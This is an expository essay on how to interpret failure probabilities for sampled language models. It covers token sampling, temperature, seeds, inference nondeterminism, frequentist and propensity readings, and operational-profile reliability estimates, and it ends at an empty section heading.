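# Propensity and frequency interpretations of failure probabilities for sampled language models

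## What a claim of one failure per million uses leaves unsaid

A failure probability is a number assigned to something that usually works, such as a valve or a computer program. Developers now estimate failure probabilities for language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and "one failure per million uses" is an estimate of this kind. Philosophers have disputed for more than a century what such probabilities are, and two of their answers are relevant here. In one, the number is a frequency, the share of failures in some series of uses, and in the other it is a propensity, a tendency of the system to fail. The choice between them is awkward for language models because they pick their words at random, yet the randomness comes from a program that makes the same picks every time it starts from the same number under the same conditions.

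Researchers already work with very low failure rates. An OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour on a scale from 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns of conversation. In related work, OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, had five of its models write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates this small matter because models are used so often. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public has the model. At one failure per million uses, a service with a hundred million uses a day would fail about a hundred times a day.

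A use is one prompt sent to the service and the one response it returns. A failure is a response that breaks a requirement stated in advance, so the failure rate depends on the requirement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, and scores a refusal to answer as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its responses. It scored 63.0% on the test's strictest measure, which requires all sixteen responses across four closely related prompts to be correct, and would have scored 67.4% if refusals had counted as successes.

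### Why the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time

The prompt is the text a user sends. The model processes it as tokens, chunks of text that in English are usually between one character and one word long. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which makes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!".

A language model generates a sampled response one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next set of probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives an example in which the most likely next word has a probability of 0.45, so the program picks a different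 word more often than not. If the most likely word had that probability at ten steps in a row, only about one response in 2,900 would use the most likely word at all ten. Two runs of the same prompt therefore soon produce different text, even though the model has not changed.

Most of these differences are harmless changes in phrasing, but some matter. Suppose a user asks for a sum and the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a wrong digit in the answer. The same question will then get a wrong answer once in a thousand times, on average. A wrong token sampled early in a long response can do more damage, because the rest of the response builds on it.

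Raising a language model's temperature setting makes its choice of the next token more random. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token. Anthropic's *Glossary* links high temperatures with varied and surprising wording, and low ones with the most probable phrasing. Lowering the temperature does not by itself eliminate failures. In the experiments of *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), failure probabilities rose steadily with temperature but did not vanish at the low end. Customers also cannot always control the setting. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use a default of 1.0 in their APIs, and that several leading models now reject other values. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 return an error.

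An ordinary program computes the random numbers needed for the random picks. It starts with one number, the seed, and derives from it a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream, so OpenAI has offered programmers a seed setting to make responses more repeatable. OpenAI promises only a best effort, however, and says in *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* that responses will "mostly be identical". Changes to the company's servers can alter a response even when the seed and the other settings match.

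The phrase "the same conditions" needs a careful definition. Here it means the same set-up, which is everything held fixed when the program generates a response: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the temperature, the sampling method, the software and the hardware.

### The two things that vary, and the average over them

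Even when the set-up is fixed, the prompt and the random numbers change from use to use. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, describes a language model as a fixed function of two inputs, the tokens of the prompt and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The same pair of inputs always produces the same response. Simmons also assumes that the two inputs are independent. The user cannot see the random numbers when typing the prompt, and the source of the random numbers has no access to what the user typed. This seems a fair assumption for a service open to the public.

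Whether a given use fails then depends on both the prompt and the seed. Some prompts may get a good response with every seed, while others get a bad one with a few seeds or with all of them. The per-prompt failure probability, written p(x), is the probability that a response to prompt x fails when the program draws a fresh seed. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, use the same quantity and call it latent because a handful of responses will not reveal it. A tester who tries a prompt once can only observe a failure rate of 0 or 1, whatever p(x) is.

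To get from single prompts to the whole service, each prompt has to count in proportion to how often people send it. Let w(x) be the share of all uses in which the prompt is x. Then

overall failure rate = Σ w(x) · p(x),

where the sum runs over all the prompts that people send. Each term is the probability that the next use brings prompt x and also ends in failure. Take a tiny service that receives only two prompts. One makes up 90% of uses and never fails. The other makes up 10% and has p(x) = 0.02. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or two failures per thousand uses. If the second prompt became twice as popular, the rate would double, and nobody would have touched the program. The weights come from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the prompts and conditions met in actual use. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, define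 their target in the same way, as an average of each input's failure probability, except that they give every input equal weight and judge each by a majority vote over several responses.

An average failure rate does not show how many prompts can produce a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but far too few to find many of the prompts that contributed to it. The second count may be too high, because an automated judge labelled the responses, and its labels matched a human's on only 80% of a sample of 200. Over 150 responses to a prompt, such a judge will sometimes report a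 failure that did not happen. Still, 764 of the original 771 prompts failed again in the longer run, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Small differences between prompts can matter as much as the random seed. *Humanity's First Exam* includes four spatial puzzles that share the same logic and differ only in surface details. Fifteen of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 responses, while the other three versions together produced 11. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) concludes more generally, from its own experiments with reworded requests, that the failure probability for a single prompt, taken alone, is no guide to how the model behaves.

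### Two readings of the rate

On the frequency reading, a failure probability is the share of uses that fail in a specified series or population. The simplest version counts only actual uses. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls hypothetical frequentism, takes the share that would emerge if the series continued forever. Either way, someone has to specify which uses to include, and that set is called the reference class.

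On the propensity reading, a probability is a tendency of the set-up to produce an outcome. In the single-case version, the probability measures how strongly the set-up tends to fail on one occasion. In the long-run version, the set-up tends to produce failures at a stable frequency when the same conditions recur many times.

A person who says "one failure per million uses" may have either reading in mind, or neither. The arithmetic above is the same for both.

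### Three services with one rate

Consider three services, each of which fails once per million uses.

In service A, every prompt x has the same failure probability, p(x) = 1 in a million, so a failure occurs only with a rare seed.

In service B, one prompt in a million always fails, whatever the seed, and the rest never do.

In service C, one prompt in a thousand has p(x) = 1 in a thousand. The rest never fail.

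"One prompt in a million" here means one in a million of the prompts that people send, with repeats included, and not one in a million of the different prompts that anyone could write. With that understood, the formula gives the same result each time:

| Service | Share of uses with a prompt that can fail | p(x) for those prompts | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
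| B | 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 1/1,000,000 |
| C | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

Counting successes and failures alone will not distinguish them either. If prompts arrive independently and each use gets a fresh seed, a million uses of any of the three will produce one failure on average, and no failures about 37% of the time.

The three cases are deliberately pure, and real models mix them. Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to each model six times. Averaged over the models, roughly half of the shortfall from perfect reliability came from prompts that failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that failed on only some. Six tries are too few to show that a prompt always fails, since a prompt with p(x) = 0.9 would fail all six more than half the time. Some of the prompts that failed every try may therefore not be true cases of the kind in service B. The researchers also chose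 prompts that models had a record of failing, so the even split may not hold for the prompts that ordinary users send.

Kim and colleagues found failures clustered in a way that looks more like B or C than A. They took school word problems and produced about 100,000 versions of each by swapping names and numbers. On a problem about a juggler with some blue golf balls, about 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one of these, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24, and it repeated this sort of mistake in many responses. The majority vote makes the clustering clearer because it filters out the occasional wrong answers that a service like A would produce.

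Suppose an operator has one of the three services but does not know which, and the advertised rate is correct. The operator finds a single failed response in the records, together with the prompt that led to it. What does that failure show if the service is A, and would it show the same thing if the service were B or C?

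## Finding where chance enters the system

In service A, a failure occurs only with a rare seed, while in service B the seed makes no difference. Distinguishing these two kinds of failure requires knowing what a seed does, which is easiest to see by following the program as it chooses a single token.

### From scores to a token

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which according to Aboulalaâ usually holds between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The program turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

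P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to a vocabulary of three tokens with invented scores.

| Token | Score | P at T = 0.5 | P at T = 1 | P at T = 2 | Interval at T = 1 |
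|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 0.982 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.867 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.018 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.867 to 0.984 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.984 to 1 |

The last column shows the next step. The program computes running totals of the probabilities, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as long as its token's probability. The program then takes a number u between 0 and 1 from its random stream and picks the token whose interval contains u. If u is 0.52, the answer is Canberra, but if u is 0.95, the answer is Sydney, which is wrong.

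Every step before the number u enters is ordinary arithmetic, so any chance involved in a sampled response comes in with u. Philosophers disagree about whether a computed number can supply real chances.

### How the seed fixes the whole response

The numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that holds one number, its state, and updates it by a fixed rule. A toy generator might multiply the state by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With a seed of 7, its next four states are 6, 1, 8 and 11. Dividing each by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875 as the first four values of u. Real generators have much larger states and better rules, but they work on the same principle.

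The prompt therefore determines the first set of scores, the seed determines the first u, and together these determine the first token. The program adds that token to the text, which determines the second set of scores, and the seed has already determined the second u. The same reasoning applies to each later token until the response ends. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a computer-checked proof for an inference engine, the software that runs a model and serves its responses. Their proof assumes that the same text always gets exactly the same scores, a condition that most servers do not meet.

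Where the condition holds, p(x) is the fraction of seeds that produce a failure. The toy generator has 16 possible seeds, so p(x) can only be 0, 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. If the program instead picks one of 2³² equally likely seeds (about 4.3 billion), a p(x) of one in a million means that about 4,295 seeds produce a failure on that prompt and the rest produce a success.

With only 2¹⁶ (65,536) seeds, the smallest nonzero p(x) is about 1.5 in 100,000. No prompt can have a failure probability of one in a million, so Service A could not exist on such a system. The overall failure rate could still be one in a million, because it is an average over prompts. For example, this would happen if about one use in fifteen involved a prompt with exactly one failing seed and all other prompts had none.

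### What temperature does to a rare token

Under the softmax formula, the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities at temperature T is their ratio at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the ratio, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio.

Suppose a failing token has a probability of one in a million at T = 1, and one dominant alternative has nearly all the rest. The failing token's probability rises to about one in a thousand at T = 2 and falls to about one in a trillion at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so engines pick the highest-scoring token instead, which gives the failing token a probability of exactly zero. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, does this for any temperature below 0.00001.

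These figures hold only if a single alternative dominates. If ten good tokens shared the probability equally, the failing token would rise to only about one in 3,200 at T = 2, because each good token would start with a lower probability and lose less of it to the failing token. If the wrong token has the highest score, however, lowering the temperature makes the failure more likely, and at zero the program picks the wrong token every time. This is one reason the failure rates mentioned earlier did not vanish at low temperatures.

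Because of these effects, *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) treats changing the temperature as effectively changing the model. A failure rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

### How truncation makes some failures impossible

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and the many tiny probabilities add up. In Aboulalaâ's example, a tail of implausible tokens together holds 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never picking a token from the tail is about one in four million. Engines therefore usually cut off the tail before sampling.

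Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, often between 0.9 and 0.95. This p is a setting unrelated to p(x). vLLM sets the score of every removed token to minus infinity, so softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero and the probabilities of the remaining tokens sum to one.

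In the Australian example at T = 1, Canberra and Sydney have a combined probability of 0.984. A top-p threshold of 0.95 keeps both and removes Melbourne, so no seed can produce Melbourne at this step. The cut also raises the probability of Sydney, the other wrong answer, from 0.117 to 0.119. Engines normally apply the temperature before they truncate, so the temperature affects which tokens are kept. At T = 2, Canberra and Sydney have a combined probability of only 0.910, below the threshold, so Melbourne stays in and its probability rises from zero to 0.090.

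Truncation also changes how a one-in-a-million failure is likely to occur. At a threshold of 0.95, a token survives only if it and all less probable tokens together hold more than 5% of the probability. A token with a probability of one in a million would survive only if at least 50,000 other tokens were equally rare or rarer, which is true at few steps in a response. A rare failure in a truncated system is more likely to come from several mildly unlikely choices in a row, such as three tokens with a probability of one in a hundred each.

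### How real engines draw their random numbers

The textbook method compares one random number with a running total of the token probabilities. vLLM's usual method gives each token the same chance of being picked but suits graphics chips (GPUs) better. It draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. The random numbers follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are more common than large ones.

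If Eᵢ is the random number for token i, then Eᵢ / P(i) behaves like a waiting time that is shorter on average for likelier tokens. The sampler picks the token with the shortest waiting time, which is token i with probability exactly P(i). With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a 500-token response uses up to 50 million random numbers, though one seed can fix them all.

A rare token wins this race only when its number is extremely small, so the smallest number the generator can produce matters. In *Fix FP64 Gumbel precision coverage*, vLLM contributor tianyu-z (2026) drew 200 million numbers at each of two precisions. None fell below 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 in 100 million) at the default 32-bit precision, while eight did at 64-bit precision.

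To test whether the gap affects which tokens are chosen, tianyu-z set up a race between one dominant token and 262,144 very rare ones. Each rare token had a probability of about one in 800 million, so together they should have won roughly once in 3,000 races, or about 33 times in 100,000. Over 100,000 races, they won 32 times in the 64-bit version and never in the 32-bit version, where a win by any of them had become impossible or close to it.

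The test is extreme by design, and tianyu-z describes the effect on ordinary generation as usually tiny. A token with a probability of one in a million is about seventeen times more likely than the cutoff, so it should still appear at roughly the right rate. The one-in-a-trillion token from the temperature example would in practice never be sampled. According to its documentation, JAX, a numerical library from Google, has a similar limit, with default sampling that is biased for events less likely than about one in ten million. A more precise mode moves the limit to about one in 100 trillion but roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. vLLM also offers 64-bit numbers but leaves them off by default because they slow most chips down considerably. For rates far below one in a million, a probability calculated from the model's scores may therefore differ from the rate at which the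 running system fails.

According to a comment in vLLM's code, requests without their own seed are the common case. The engine draws their random numbers from a shared stream, so the numbers a request gets depend on what the server has already processed. On one family of AMD chips, the code can give every unseeded request in a processing step the same set of random numbers. Each response still has the right probabilities on its own, but if two users send the same prompt and the server processes both in the same step, their responses are not independent trials.

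Adding a seed afterwards does not recreate the original conditions either. On Nvidia chips, vLLM often uses a separate sampling library, FlashInfer, for unseeded requests, but uses its own routine when a request has a seed. The two routines sample from the same probabilities but can pick different tokens. According to FlashInfer, the same seed can also produce a different token if the request's position in the batch changes.

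### When the same input gives different responses

The scores can change between runs even when all the random numbers are fixed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. The engine makes no random picks at that setting, so all the responses should have matched, but the lab got 80 different ones. The most common appeared 78 times.

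All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, including the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. From the next token, 992 responses gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". If an operator had required the word "Queens" there, the service would have failed eight times in a thousand, even though no token was drawn at random.

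A language model gives the same prompt slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet, because of rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the fastest way to divide that work on a GPU depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. The order of the additions can therefore change with the server's load.

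The lab found that a normal run of a language model contains no operation in which the order that processor cores finish matters, although many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the result was exactly the same each time. The server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same complete set of requests produces the same responses, but a single user has no control over the other requests.

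A program gives the same answer whenever its seed and running conditions are the same, provided that the running conditions include the batch. On a busy public service, those conditions will almost never repeat. Most descriptions of a set-up would leave the batch out, and p(x) then averages over the state of the server as well as over the seed. It can therefore take values other than 0 and 1 even at temperature zero.

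At temperatures above zero, the small changes in the scores shift the boundaries between the tokens' intervals, and the pick changes only if u lies right next to a boundary. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such differences occur by running 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then on a busy server, with 512 tokens each time. Typically the two responses agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. Once a single token differed, the rest of the response usually diverged almost at once. On an ordinary server, a failure near the start of a response is therefore much easier to reproduce than one that depends on a thousand earlier tokens.

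### Making the engine repeatable, and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses with the standard engine, 55 with the first version of the new routines, and 42 with an improved version.

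Other engines adopted the idea within weeks. SGLang, an open-source rival of vLLM, added a deterministic mode with a seed for each request, which makes responses repeatable even above temperature zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in its hardest test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was about 34% for the two main versions.

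The slowdown can be greater when only a few requests need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together on SGLang and generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic response, all eleven had to use the slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens quickly, then recomputes short stretches under fixed conditions and discards any tokens that do not match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch to a repeatable shape, which lets the engine keep most of its fast routines.

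A deterministic mode may also not be fully deterministic. Qin and colleagues tested whether scores stayed bit-for-bit identical in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under four kinds of change: a different batch, a prompt processed in pieces, a text processed all at once instead of token by token, and reuse of stored results from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between token-by-token and all-at-once processing. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, all four configurations had mismatches under every kind of change. The researchers' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

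A mismatch in the scores need not change any token, and Qin and colleagues note that it is not necessarily a bug. But it matters when investigating a failure. An investigator can estimate how unlikely a failed response was by feeding the finished text back into the model and reading off the probabilities, but these may differ slightly from the ones the engine used when it generated the response. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the batch-invariant mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which it has worked.

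Hardware can also affect the output. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with the same chips and software, in which every score and token matched. Between two generations of Nvidia chip, the scores differed by about one part in ten million, which is enough to change the chosen token when the choice is close.

### What to log for an exact replay

An operator who wants to replay a failed use exactly needs a record from the time of the use. It should contain:

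- the full prompt as tokens, including the system prompt, any earlier conversation and anything the service inserted;
- the exact version of the model's weights and the number format in which they ran;
- the temperature, the top-k and top-p settings, the maximum length and any other sampling option;
- the seed, the type of generator and its state when the response began or, for a request without its own seed, the state of the shared stream and the request's position in each batch;
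- the sampling routine and the precision of its random numbers;
- the versions of the engine and its libraries, since a recent correction to FlashInfer changed the tokens that some seeds produce;
- the chip model and the number of chips that shared the work, because LMSYS found its mode repeatable on one or two chips but not yet on larger groups;
- the size of each batch, the way the engine split the prompt and any stored results it reused, unless the engine demonstrably gives the same scores regardless;
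- the tokens of the response, and ideally a checksum of the scores, so that the operator can tell whether the replay really matched.

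## Reading the rate as a frequency over the prompts people send

If a log records every detail of one use of a model, an exact replay always ends the same way, so the failure rate for that use is either 0 or 1. A rate of one in a million must therefore describe something larger, which on the frequency reading is a collection of uses.

### Venn, Reichenbach and von Mises

The Victorian logician John Venn gave the simplest version of the view. He described a series whose individual members vary unpredictably, while the proportion with some feature settles down as the series grows. He wrote of the proportion of boys and girls among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion", a line Alan Hájek quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hájek calls this view finite frequentism. Under this view, a language model's failure rate is the number of failures in the service's history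 divided by the number of uses.

The definition is easy to apply, but under it the observed frequency can never differ from the rate by luck. Suppose service A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, and its operator retires it after exactly a million uses. There is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. On the finite view, the rate is whatever fraction of those uses failed, so the count cannot be misleading. A service retired after 400,000 uses could not have a rate of one in a million, because its rate would be zero with no failures and at least one in 400,000 otherwise. Hájek points out that, by the same logic, every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased.

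Partly because of such problems, later frequentists moved to infinite series, as Venn had already begun to do. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher, identified probability with the limit of the running frequency. The limit is one in a million if, for any margin of error, however small, the frequency eventually comes within that margin of one in a million and stays there.

In some series, the failure rate has no limit. Suppose an operator alternates between a version that never fails and one that fails twice per million uses, and keeps each version for ten times as long as the one before. The running failure rate then swings between about 0.2 and 1.8 per million forever. Reichenbach excluded series of this kind.

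Richard von Mises set a stricter condition in 1919, in what *Roots of Randomness* describes as the first axiomatisation of probability theory. He assigned probabilities only within a collective, an infinite series of outcomes that satisfies two axioms. The axiom of convergence requires each outcome's frequency to have a limit. The axiom of randomness requires that limit to stay the same in any infinite part of the series selected by a rule that decides whether to include a use before looking at its outcome. The rule may consider the use's position and earlier outcomes. In a casino, this means that no system for choosing when to bet can improve a gambler's results.

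A service that failed on exactly every millionth use would satisfy the first axiom but break the second, because the rule "take every millionth use" would select only failures. Real services could break the second axiom in less artificial ways. Suppose users of service B resend the same prompt after a bad answer. A bad prompt always fails in that service, so the second try fails too. If traffic is light, uses right after a failure will fail far more often than once per million.

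The axiom also needs a limit on what counts as a rule. For any series with infinitely many failures, some list of positions contains only failures. If every list counted as a rule, no mixed series would satisfy the axiom. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed, in effect, that a computer program must be able to carry out the rule.

Under Church's proposal, repeated responses to one prompt from one seeded stream do not, strictly speaking, form a collective unless the prompt always succeeds or always fails, because a program can compute a pseudorandom generator's numbers in advance. The toy generator described earlier returns to its starting state after 16 steps. If each response used one of its numbers, the results for a single prompt would repeat every 16 responses, and the rule "take every sixteenth response" would select only successes or only failures. Real generators take far longer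 to repeat, but a program can still compute their numbers. An engineer can reply by allowing only rules that somebody might really use, or by taking fresh seeds from an unpredictable physical source. Sampling over the prompts people send also helps, because no program computes what strangers will type.

### Why von Mises gave no probability to a single case

On von Mises's definition, a probability belongs to an outcome within a collective. One person's death is a single event, so it has no limiting frequency. The person also belongs to many series with different limits, and the definition gives no rule for choosing among them. Learning more about the person's health only moves the person into another series. Von Mises therefore concluded that the phrase "probability of death", applied to an individual, "has no meaning at all for us".

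This was a deliberate restriction of the subject. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises says the theory aims only to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events. Broad (1937), reviewing von Mises's book, reports that he compared "probability" to "work", a word physicists gave a narrow, measurable meaning that left out most of its everyday uses. Von Mises proposed to treat "probability" in the same way, starting from games of chance, insurance and some physical problems, where people already calculated with it successfully.

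Someone who follows von Mises can accept that a service fails once per million uses, but would consider it meaningless to assign any probability of failure to a single use, such as the one that failed last Tuesday.

### An urn for a deterministic program

For more than forty years, engineers have applied failure frequencies to programs with no random steps, including the software that shuts down British nuclear reactors in an emergency. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin uses the model of drawing balls from an urn to explain the reasoning in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*.

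The urn holds M balls, of which w are white and the rest black. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. The chance of white is w/M on every draw. If the person kept a white ball instead, the chance of white on the next draw would fall to (w − 1)/(M − 1). Putting the ball back makes the draws a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability each time. Over many draws, the share that come up white tends towards w/M.

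Ladkin then numbers the balls from 1 to M. Each number stands for an input to the program, and the ball is white if the program succeeds on that input and black if it fails. Only the draw is random, because each ball keeps its color, just as a deterministic program always gives the same result for the same input.

Users send some inputs more often than others, so each ball now has two numbers, a blue one unique to that ball and a red one that identifies the input. If D(j) of the S balls have red number j, the chance of drawing input j is D(j)/S. Balls with the same red number have the same colour.

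Finally, Ladkin fills the urn from the program's operating history, adding one ball each time the program runs. Suppose the log contains six runs with input 1, three with input 2 and one with input 3, and only input 3 causes a failure. The urn then holds nine white balls and one black one, and the failure rate is one in ten, even though each input always gives the same result.

Language models need one more step because the program picks tokens at random. Ladkin handles a nondeterministic operation by splitting the program in two. The first part runs up to and including that operation. The second part is a set of deterministic programs, one for each memory state the operation might produce. How often each program runs depends on how often the operation produces its state.

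Ladkin warns that many such operations cause a combinatorial explosion, and a 500-token response contains 500 random picks. The program can avoid this if it draws a fresh seed at the start of each response and runs deterministically from there, since only the seed draw is then unpredictable. Each ball can then stand for one prompt paired with one seed, and p(x) is the share of black balls among those with the red number x. In service A, for each red number, one ball in a million is black. In service B, a few red numbers have only black balls and the rest have no black balls.

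The urn represents the program faithfully only if, among other conditions, somebody records every failure correctly. Ladkin imagines a blind person who draws from an urn of white balls and guesses the colour each time. Half the reports will be "black", so nobody can learn what the urn contains from them.

Another condition is that every run starts from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, recount a story about Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents as a seed. Someone reportedly added code to clear that memory, and the random-number generator stopped working properly. A correctly working system therefore carries state from one run to the next, which breaks the condition. A language model server also breaks it when requests share one random stream. Including the seed in each ball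 solves the problem only if successive seeds behave like independent draws.

### From the urn to a formula

The proportion of black balls in the deterministic urn has a name in engineering, the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. A demand is an occasion on which the program has to act, and it corresponds to a use. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies the term to dangerous failures of a safety function. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a formula for a deterministic program that, with the same weights w(x) as before, becomes

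PFD = Σ w(x) · F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if input x causes a failure and 0 if it does not. Replacing F(x) with p(x) gives the earlier formula for the overall failure rate.

A program with many faults can still be reliable if the inputs that trigger them have small weights. In 1984, Adams published a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the known faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. With 5,000 machines in service, such a fault would still cause about one failure a year, which is presumably how engineers found it. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures per year on one machine. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

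The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose a tester finds a thousand prompts on which the model always fails, but people send each of them only once in a trillion uses. Together they add one failure per billion uses to the overall rate. A single prompt on which the model always fails, and which people send once in a million uses, adds a thousand times as much.

### Operational profiles for language models

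*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. If each task fails independently with probability q, the reliability over n tasks is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, the model has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 tasks without a failure.

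HIP-LLM divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into narrower areas. It estimates a success probability for each area from test results, sharing information between areas in the same domain, which helps where data are scarce. It then averages the estimates using weights from the operational profile. Because assessors may start from different assumptions, it repeats the calculation over a range of them and reports a band of results.

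The researchers tested four models, with no memory carried over between tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high-school students. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. The researchers then varied the assumed mix of the two kinds of question. The table shows the failure rates from weighting the raw scores by each mix, without the statistical refinements of the full method.

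| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples from the first row to the last, although the model and its answers are the same in every row. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate changes much less because its two scores are close together.

GPT-4o's 55.2% may be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 82.0% on the same questions, yet GPT-4o ranks above it in the paper's description of its fitted results for RACE-H. The calculation shows how a change of mix affects a rate whatever the true score is, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

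The three mixes were also invented. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, so they based their standard weights on the sizes of the test sets. In a simulation with a known true reliability of 58.6%, the correct weights did not always make the estimate more accurate. With small samples, the simplest estimator was off by 0.8 percentage points with the correct weights and 1.3 with the test-set weights. With ten times as much data, the errors were 0.7 and 0.5. A wrong profile badly distorts the estimate only if it moves weight between areas with very different failure rates.

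Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, concludes more broadly that reliability belongs to a model together with a population of users. Populations differ in what they ask, what they count as a failure, and how they phrase the same request. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, by up to 76 percentage points. Two groups could therefore ask the same questions equally often but see different failure rates because they format their prompts differently. The experiments didn't measure which formats people choose, so they show that such gaps are possible but not how common they are in ordinary use.

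### Two groups of users and one model

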